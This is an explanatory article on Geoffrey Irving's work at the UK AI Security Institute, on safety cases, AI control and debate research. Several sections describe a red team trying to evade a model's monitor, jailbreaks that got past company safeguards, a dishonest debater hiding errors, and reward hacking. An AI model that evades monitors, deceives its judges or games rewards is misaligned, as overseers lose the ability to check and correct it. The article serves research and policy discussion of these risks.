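# Geoffrey Irving on why governments should do alignment research

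## 2023 to 2024: Why Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK government

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what people intend, including when nobody can check its work. He led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. In April 2024 he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He became its Chief Scientist, and left in 2026 to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Throughout, he argued publicly that governments need their own technical safety researchers.

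Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and worked for years on computational physics and geometry, some of it for film studios. *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *Up*. At Google Brain he co-led N2Formal, a project on proving theorems with neural networks. He moved to OpenAI in 2017 and led its Reflection Team, which worked on safety. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team. DeepMind described the team's job in a recruitment notice as making highly capable agents do what humans want, even when humans find it hard to know what that is. His best-known idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge can then supervise work they couldn't assess alone.

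### A department with one expert

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and an evaluation tests what such a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In early 2023, the companies that built frontier models ran nearly all the evaluations of them. The British government set up a taskforce that year to run its own. When Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job.

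The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained why it existed in its first progress report, published on 7 September, the day it took that name. It argued that AI companies would be "marking their own homework" unless a neutral third party developed the tests, and that the government lacked state capacity, meaning the staff, skill and equipment to understand and act on a problem itself. Hogarth cited a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that nobody in government could get AI right, and replied that this had to change. After 11 weeks, he counted a little over 50 years of combined frontier AI experience on the team, a crude measure that still shows how little expertise the government started with. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became the Taskforce's Research Director, and David Krueger, an alignment researcher then at Cambridge, helped to plan its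 research.

On 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become AISI, with Hogarth still as chair. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the Taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed in the department. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers also argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge, a reason that has little to do with companies' honesty. They said the institute would test for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control, which is the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. The institute would not regulate, certify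 any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Irving accepted a post as Research Director in December 2023, a month after the change, so he never worked for the Taskforce. In *AI Safety Institute*, the February 2024 progress report that announced the appointment, Hogarth (2024) recalled a potential recruit saying in July 2023 that the government might hire some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

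### The argument from coordination

Irving published his reasons in October 2024, six months into the job, in a short essay, *Why I joined AISI*. He compresses much of his argument into single sentences that need some explanation.

Irving thought safety research was moving too slowly relative to AI itself. Every existing technical approach still had some conceptual or empirical milestone to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the gaps for years. One example is debate, which Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem, and a judge who had not seen the problem decided who was right. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, in August 2026 that Barnes fixed several flaws but got stuck on one. The dishonest debater could build an argument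 so complicated that the honest one suspected a mistake but couldn't locate it, which left the judge with a plausible case and no rebuttal. Irving said in the same interview that there was still no good solution.

Irving expected that alignment research could produce good solutions given enough time. If so, time is the scarce resource, and a researcher who believes this has reason to ask whether anyone can obtain more of it.

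Irving wrote that companies can't easily put caution ahead of speed by themselves. Most of their leaders and staff mean well, but they face constant market pressure to move fast. A firm that holds a model back for another three months of safety work gives its rivals that time to gain ground, even if the rivals would also have liked to wait. In *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), a profile in TIME's list of influential people in AI, he said that even companies that want to prioritise safety "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

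When each firm would accept more caution if the others did too, companies and governments can solve the problem by agreeing on safer choices that none would make alone under competition. Irving gave governments a key role in this. The slides for his 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, already listed trust and cooperation between AI labs, and between governments, among the aims of OpenAI's policy work. The 2024 essay doesn't explain why a government should be better placed to do this than, say, an industry body. Ministers had given part of an answer in the UK government paper on the new institute, saying that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell each other, and that a public institute could act as a trusted go-between.

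To play that part, officials need to understand the subject. When AISI announced his appointment, Irving told UKTN that coordination "requires deep capability within government" (*AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*). The essay argues that governments and the public can make informed decisions only about risks that somebody has brought into the open, and that producing this evidence is technical work.

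Few people were doing that work, and very few of them were senior. AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. Irving thought every part of AI safety was understaffed, but technical work close to policy most of all, so one more experienced person would make a larger difference there than on a company's safety team. He also said it would be bad if every safety researcher moved into policy-adjacent work. He had asked a lot of people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI. This is weak evidence, since he didn't say how many he asked or what they knew about the alternatives, but it suggests that his view of where the shortage lay was not unusual among people he trusted.

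Irving also had a more personal reason for leaving. Technical safety work inside a company improves safety but also speeds up AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, and revenue from that product funds the next model. Irving believed that the benefits outweigh this drawback in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day" and described it as a relief to be doing work he was confident was good overall. His unease doesn't refute the case for staying at a company, and a reader who accepts his assessment of safety work there could conclude that it shouldn't guide anyone else's decision.

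### Will governments act on evidence?

Even if AISI produces excellent evidence, Irving's argument still needs governments to act on it. The most pointed doubts about this come partly from Krueger, who helped set up the institute. He spent about six months with the Taskforce and AISI before returning to academic work and advocacy. A year later he co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), on how demands for evidence can delay policy. They do not discuss Irving. They criticize the view that regulation should wait until evidence of harm meets a high standard. Their main precedents are tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, where industries met each new finding with a call for further study. They also point out that engineers can take a run of successes as proof of safety, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine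 times before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues would start with rules that oblige companies to document and disclose what they know, and settle the harder questions afterwards. So they agree with Irving that governments need much better evidence, and would presumably want something like AISI to exist. But they disagree with the order the UK government had chosen, in which the institute would first study the risks and its findings would then inform regulation. If they are right, a government can keep studying the risks for as long as it likes, and having a research institute makes the delay look respectable.

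Irving's answer is that he saw the evidence put to use. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in May 2026, he recalled that in his first days officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made at the summit in South Korea in May 2024. He added that he had seen technical research feed into important policy choices many times, mostly out of public view. Outsiders can't check those private cases, but they can check whether companies kept a promise they made in Seoul. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, their plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models. Four had done so when Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI* that October. By the following February more than 11 had, according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post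 by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, including Irving. Precise wording in a government-brokered text seems to have led companies to publish their frameworks. This is a modest kind of coordination, and it falls some way short of a government restricting a company because of what the government's researchers found.

### Can a British institute move American companies?

Most frontier developers are American, and AISI could not compel any of them to cooperate. Its access to unreleased models depended on promises companies had made around the Bletchley summit. In February 2024 Hogarth reported that testing before release had begun. That spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, discussed the companies' explanations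 in its newsletter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases.

How badly this reflects on the companies depends on what they had promised, which is hard to establish. In comments below the newsletter, one of its writers concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had broken its spirit, but that nobody had published a text for them to violate. The episode supports Irving's argument in one respect, because firms that resist testing when it might slow a release are behaving as he said the market makes them behave. It also weakens his argument, because the companies showed that they could turn down the government body that was supposed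 to help.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of AI on society, published *Safety first?* a few days before the 2024 Seoul summit. It argued that Parliament should give AISI and other regulators powers comparable to those of medicines regulators, which have the final word on whether a drug goes on sale. AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to one. Where it did get access to a model, it could usually only send prompts, without seeing the training data, and the company could change the model after the test, so that the public used something AISI had never examined. The Institute wanted Britain to use access to its market of nearly 70 million people as leverage over companies. It agreed with Irving that the public needs safety research independent of industry, but thought the research would count for little without legal force behind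 it, whereas Irving's essay treats the supply of people and evidence as the bottleneck and does not ask for new powers.

In the TIME profile that September, Irving said "There may be future developments on the regulatory side," so companies would do well to cooperate now. He thought such pressure was appropriate and said it had already motivated many of them to work with AISI. This plausibly explains why a firm might cooperate with an institute that has no authority over it, but it also makes the institute's influence depend on how seriously companies take the prospect of a law. A year later, Hersey (2025) noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models for testing. Companies that didn't expect one had less reason to cooperate.

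### Safety cases

While Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on, given that AISI already had evaluations covered. Someone asked in reply what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. He ended up spending most of his time on safety cases. In *Reflections on AISI*, he later estimated that his technical advising was at first roughly 80% safety cases and 20% everything else, from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress.

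A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety used to mean following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm could comply with the rules without assessing its system as a whole. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is not.

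The models of 2024 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, so AISI considered capability tests sufficient for addressing loss of control. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which Irving co-authored, calls this reasoning an inability argument. It no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. The developer then has to show either that the safeguards would hold against a model trying to get past them, or that the model would behave well even though it could do otherwise. Irving's research was meant to map out these arguments before anyone needed them.

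The template lays an argument out as claims, arguments and evidence. Its own subject is cyberattacks, but the same layout fits an example that AISI used for loss of control, in which a red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tries to defeat the controls around a model. A much simplified version might run:

- Claim: this model, working as a coding agent inside the company, cannot get past the system that monitors it, even if it tries.
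- Argument: a red team playing the part of a hostile model could not get past the monitoring, and the team is at least as good at this as the model is.
- Evidence: records of the team's attempts; tests comparing the model's skill at evading monitors with the team's; details of the time, tools and rewards the team had.

The argument depends mostly on whether the team is at least as good at attacking as the model. If the model is better, the team's failures don't prove that the model would fail too. A reviewer would also want to know whether the test resembled real use and what the rules forbade the team from trying. Writing the argument down exposes these questions. It also helps a company and a government coordinate, because if they disagree about a release, they can at least find the step they disagree on.

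AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. Too many steps would depend on experiments that no one had run, and researchers disagreed even about whether capable models would try to subvert their controls. So the institute set out to write sketches with two frontier companies and outside groups such as Redwood Research. Researchers had not even agreed on how safe is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues illustrate their sketch with a threshold of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a number because they say no one can reliably measure AI risk against one.

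Safety cases have critics in the older industries too, who say they give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. There is little evidence that they prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the AI versions depart from the established methods of safety-critical engineering in ways that limit their effectiveness. A sketch full of assumptions is a reasonable way to find out what research is missing, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a model. A company under the pressures Irving described has a strong incentive to blur the difference between those two uses.

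## 2025: What changed when the Safety Institute became the Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, ten months after Irving joined the AI Safety Institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would now be called the AI Security Institute. His department explained in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse.

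The change brought new work and new partners. A criminal misuse team would study these crimes with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. The institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

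Both claims can be true only if the institute had never done much on bias. Kyle implied this ten days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), where he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". But Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The government had therefore dropped a public commitment, however much or little the institute had done about bias.

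### What the critics feared

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought inaction could turn the public against the technology. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance. He did not say who would test frontier models for bias.

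The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, raised a different objection that bears more directly on Irving's work. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it pointed out that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that fail by themselves. It noted that every harm on the government's new list had a human perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. An AI system that deceives its operators or resists being shut down has no human perpetrator, and this was the risk Irving had been writing safety cases for.

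The press release supports that reading, but Kyle's speech does not. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he listed "how AI could undermine human control" among the institute's subjects and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. His letter to Onwurah repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves. Loss of control therefore stayed in the institute's remit on paper, although the press release did not show this.

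Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the defence partnership. She feared that superficial checks in the name of security would give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready" for military use, and wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services and science, and said they would seek similar deals. Khlaaf's point applies well beyond defence because, although a separate Sovereign AI unit arranged the agreement, a government that hopes to run its services on a company's models has some reason not to want bad test results about them.

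The timing also makes it plausible that the government chose the new name to please Washington. Days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised AI safety efforts, as MacKenzie noted in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The government gave other reasons for both the refusal and the new name. Brad Carson, president of MacKenzie's organisation, the American group ARI, took the change calmly, saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

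Irving appears to have made no public statement about the new name. The institute later added a note about it to his 2024 essay, but he doesn't mention the change in *Reflections on AISI*.

### The work after the change

A year later, Irving described the institute's work on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. The institute concentrated on three catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Other teams studied effects on society, including whether models can change people's political views and whether users come to rely on them emotionally. The institute was still working on all four concerns that ministers listed in 2023: misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. Its staff had grown to about 250, close to 100 of them in technical teams. It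 had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

Work on loss of control and alignment grew. The Safety Case Team that AISI started soon after Irving arrived later split into several teams. Their work included AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get past them. At first no developer had such safeguards, so researchers built and attacked simulated ones. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed monitors of this kind by May 2026. His own specialist work had moved from safety cases to alignment.

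Two more teams tested how models behave. One used adversarial methods to provoke the models, and the other used statistics to find which conditions made them "do sketchy things", as Irving put it to The Cognitive Revolution. He said people in the UK and other governments had pushed back on the idea of loss of control, and AISI wanted to give them as much evidence as it could. The alignment team worked mainly on honesty, meaning how to get models to give people accurate information and not deceive them. In 2025, AISI also launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund.

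AISI merged a team that handled loss of control into its cyber team. Irving explained that the scenarios in which AI escapes human control overlap with hacking much more than with biology. This seems a more likely reason than a retreat from the subject, since the other teams on loss of control and alignment continued.

None of this proves that the new name helped, since models became much more capable over the same period, which would have given any safety body more reason to study loss of control. But the Center for AI Policy's fear did not come true. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the danger the group had expected the institute to neglect. They warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to a transcript of Burnham reading from the letter in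 Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they also said current safety methods have "significant limitations".

### Independent of companies, but not of ministers

AISI doesn't sell AI models, so it isn't under the commercial pressure that Irving thought made caution hard inside companies. But it has no similar protection from politicians. Kyle changed its name, gave it a new team and "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He announced these changes at a conference abroad and sent Parliament his written statement ten days later.

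Irving acknowledged this dependence, telling The Cognitive Revolution that AISI adjusts to ministers' priorities because it is "not insulated from politics in the formal sense". He also said that both the Conservative government that founded it and the Labour government that followed had supported it well, and that ministers cared enough about the risks for staff to work on what they thought was important. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, because teams that use their freedom to get results tend to be given more. A serving or departing official has reasons to be polite about ministers, but the growth of the alignment work fits what he said. That growth doesn't show what would happen under a minister who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI.

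The people in charge changed often. By the autumn of 2025, Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had become AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. A year later, de Zoete and Burnikell were running the institute.

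On 21 July 2026 the government also announced that it was abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), said that the Cabinet Office was taking over the spread of AI through the civil service, and that AI strategy and AISI would move there "to deliver this step change". This reason had little to do with safety. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the abolition and argued that creating the old department had been a rare reorganisation with a clear logic.

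The move puts the people who test AI for dangers in the same ministry as the people whose job is to get officials to use it. The Anthropic agreement had already raised this conflict of interest, and the move builds it into one department. It also puts AISI closer to the prime minister. In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November Burnham was reading the directors' letter aloud to a committee of MPs. The move may not explain this access, because AISI was already claiming "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, in a job advertisement that closed in early June, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

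### Access by agreement

AISI still could not make any company hand over a model. TIME noted in 2024 that the new government could turn it into something more like a regulator, but the government had not done so by early 2026. At that point Irving, who had earlier approved of government pressure on companies, told The Cognitive Revolution that the voluntary arrangement was "working decently well". He said companies were keeping many of their promises and also gained from taking part. AISI's red team looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and tells the developer about them before publishing anything.

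In the summer of 2025 the red team worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for longer than normal pre-release testing allows. It found a series of jailbreaks early enough for both companies to improve the filters that block dangerous requests. Irving said the team had got past the safeguards every time it tested them, although this took longer where a company had tried hard to defend a particular area, usually biology.

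Irving would not say how long the institute gets with a model before release, but he called time a "pain point". An automated test of a long task can take days to run, and early versions of a model often have faults that staff must work around. The most realistic biology tests, in which people do laboratory work with a model's help, take too long to finish before release. AISI runs those separately and uses the results to judge how far it can trust its quicker tests.

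Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, said in his introduction that not every developer takes part. Irving didn't name those that don't or describe the access any company gives. AISI can test open models without permission because anyone can download them, so the gap in its testing is limited to closed models from developers that don't take part. The secrecy means outsiders have to take Irving's word that the arrangement works.

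Calls for regulation had grown by October 2026, when Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether AISI was still fit for purpose. At the end of November the government was still relying on requests. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He proposed that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, but only as a principle for international talks. His government was also promising a cyber security bill to tighten the rules for essential services and data centres, but its summary of the bill mentions no duty to submit frontier models for testing. Irving had suggested two years earlier that the prospect of regulation was a reason to cooperate, but that regulation was still not in place.

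Liam Byrne, an MP, asked Burnham that day whether AI companies would go along with his principles. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were asking governments to step in.

### What Irving could not say

Irving had joined the government partly to bring AI risks into the open, but his position limited what he could say publicly. When Labenz asked whether his doubts about current safety methods implied at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, Irving said that as a civil servant he didn't put numbers on such things. He said AISI gave significant weight to the possibility of very fast progress, but he didn't say how fast. He also declined to discuss cooperation with China or detailed scenarios for loss of control, some of which were not public.

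Irving could still be blunt, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that current safety methods would not make AI highly reliable, that they might all fail for the same underlying reason, and that the world was not on track to be as careful as it could be. He added that most of what he was free to say was also the institute's official view.

Irving had announced his departure from AISI by June 2026, when 80,000 Hours recorded its interview with him. The host, Tom Reed, who had also worked at AISI, recalled Irving saying that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would most likely arrive within two to three years, and Irving explained why he expected it so soon. When Reed asked about the right time to slow down, Irving answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would put it some way in the past.

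He may have held these views in office or reached them later. If he already held them, he was telling the public as Chief Scientist that AI might advance quickly while thinking that superintelligence was probably two or three years away. Officials may have heard more in private. Such restraint would have been sensible, since people would have treated any date he gave as a government forecast, which ministers would then have had to defend or disown. But a researcher who joins the government to inform the public gives up some freedom to do so.

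The institute is similarly limited in what it can publish about its findings. Kyle said in Munich that AISI would share with allies the results of its tests on models from around the world, but could not discuss them publicly. The directors did publish their November 2026 warning, after the prime minister asked them to.

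## 2025 to 2026: Why Irving came to value alignment research outside AI companies

When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise policymakers. Most of the safety work he wanted to do seemed to belong inside AI companies, which had the frontier models and computing power. In May 2026, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called this view "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders".

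Irving still thought companies had an advantage in some research. Some experiments need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, at the full scale of a frontier training run. Others need complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he argued that people inside companies easily come to see the research they are best placed to do as the most important. Shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink" narrow their choices further, and the few strategies that remain may not be enough.

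Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all train some kind of character or rules into their models, use AI to help supervise AI, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thought this might work, but he didn't think anyone had a strong argument that it would. He said the companies did hardly any theory, because their staff had learned from decades of machine learning that experiments get results.

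Irving had joined AISI because it was part of the government. After this change of mind, he also thought some of its work was good simply because talented people were doing it independently. That reason would apply equally to a university or a nonprofit, so it doesn't by itself show that a government should do the research.

Irving's account of AISI's work suggests where a public body might fit in. Companies agree that jailbreaks could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have defences against this, so AISI can try to break them. People still disagree about loss of control, so AISI gathers evidence about it. He called alignment "subtler still". The systems that worry him most don't exist yet, so a government team is left with basic research that may not help any product this year.

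### Why AISI started with honesty

UK AISI's alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025. The team believed that no known technical method would stay reliable once AI passed human level. It planned to take a proposed alignment method, sketch the safety case a developer would need before relying on it, and look for the steps that nobody could yet support. Specialists could then work on one gap without having to understand the whole proposal. The team thought the problems it already knew about could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

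It began with debate, the method Irving had proposed years earlier. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lays out four claims that a developer who trained a model this way would have to defend: the model learned to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers, the model will behave the same way once people are using it, and being correct most of the time is safe enough.

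The team chose honesty because a deceptive system can hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, or let it do alignment research with less fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. The team accepted that an honest AI system doing this research could still be wrong.

It aimed to prove that a training process would produce an honest system if it had enough good data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof would normally still allow a small rate of error. People might be able to tolerate random errors, but a capable system that could choose when to be wrong might make its errors on the questions that matter most.

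Research on these problems draws on several fields outside AI. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, can help show when a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system, according to The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Learning theory deals with what a model learns from its training and why it might do well there but act unsafely elsewhere. Game theory can help predict how two debaters will behave when neither can calculate the best move. Cognitive science is relevant because a model could learn to exploit the limits of human judges.

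### Obfuscated arguments

A flaw now called the obfuscated arguments problem stopped Barnes's experiments with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano described the work in *Debate update* in 2020. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

At first, dishonest debaters won by being vague or by changing what they said they had meant. The researchers made both sides state explicit claims. They also let a debater question one of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, so that nobody could reinterpret it later. The obfuscated argument still worked after these changes, and as far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they studied.

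To build one, a debater defending a false answer supports it with a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. The argument must contain a mistake, but after enough rounds neither debater knows where it is.

A made-up example shows why the honest debater can lose. Suppose the false argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step to attack. If the judge has time to check one step, the debater has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one. The chance of finding the mistake rises to 10% if the judge can check ten steps, and reaches 90% only if the judge can check 90.

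Now suppose the honest debater has a 100-step argument in which every step is correct. The dishonest debater says there must be a mistake but can't say where. The judge checks one step and finds nothing wrong, which also happens 99 times out of 100 with the false argument. If the judge trusts any long argument that passes the check, they will accept nearly all the false ones, and they can't avoid this by distrusting long arguments without rejecting the true ones too.

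An honest AI could easily be in this position. It might know an answer from patterns it learned over millions of examples, but those patterns don't help it find the bad step in an argument written for a human. Irving told 80,000 Hours that any form of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI they couldn't judge alone, could run into the same problem. Companies testing today's models might not notice this problem, because these models lose accuracy after a few rounds of debate and can't yet sustain a long, tangled argument.

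### A partial solution

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed debate so that the second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the mistake. The first debater then challenges one of the estimates. An honest estimator can beat a false argument under these rules, but a true argument is sure to succeed only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in its steps don't overturn the conclusion.

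*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler set of rules for the same stable arguments. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the first debater asserts that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing a false assertion, and ten picks would expose at least one about 95% of the time.

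If the first debater asserts that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the opponent object that the argument is too fragile, and the first debater then loses. The 100-step argument would lose for the same reason.

This stops the dishonest debater, but it also defeats an honest one whose true argument needs every step. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when each step depends on a fuzzy human judgement. The number of times the debate must be repeated also rises quickly when the supporting claims need support of their own. With a one in four chance at each layer, a single run through three layers catches a false claim only one time in 64.

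Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how people reach them. Irving was therefore still right about fragile arguments when he said in the summer that there was no good solution. A better solution would need to use human judgement differently.

This research complicates his complaint about companies, because Brown-Cohen works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote both papers. DeepMind's alignment team also tested debate on language models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When the team trained a model to get high scores from an AI judge on maths problems, the scores kept rising but the answers soon started getting worse. Training with debate reduced this problem. At least one company therefore works on both the theory and practice of debate, but the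 work of a few DeepMind researchers doesn't show that companies in general give theory much attention.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's agenda depended on people who weren't yet working on alignment, so it set up the Alignment Project to fund them. The project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The first backers included Anthropic, a Canadian government institute and several philanthropic funders.

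Irving and the alignment team reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries. On Bluesky, Irving wrote that about 100 were very promising and that the fund needed another £13 million to £17 million to support them. By February 2026, the fund had grown to more than £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Canada's share included four projects that would each receive up to $165,000 a year.

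The number of good applications supports Irving's view that companies had left useful work undone, although the people who judged the applications promising were also trying to raise the money. The fund also partly shows why a government should be involved. A nonprofit could have handed out grants, but AISI brought together other governments, companies and charities, and its scientists advise the researchers who receive the money.

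In February ministers also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, according to The Alignment Project's website, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to say whether they have funded any important results.

### Can companies fund independent research?

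OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives reasons for the gift that are close to Irving's. The company said it was well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that companies had no such advantage in "many kinds of useful inquiry". It wanted outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models grew.

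That admission is useful because OpenAI has reason to think well of its own research. OpenAI also said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose, which is believable for the first round because the money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. Later rounds are harder to protect, because if the fund comes to rely on AI companies, its managers may hesitate to back work that could embarrass those companies, even if none of them ever asks for anything. Irving hopes theorists will find obstacles serious enough to justify slowing down, which is the kind of result a company would least like to fund.

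### Cheap automated research

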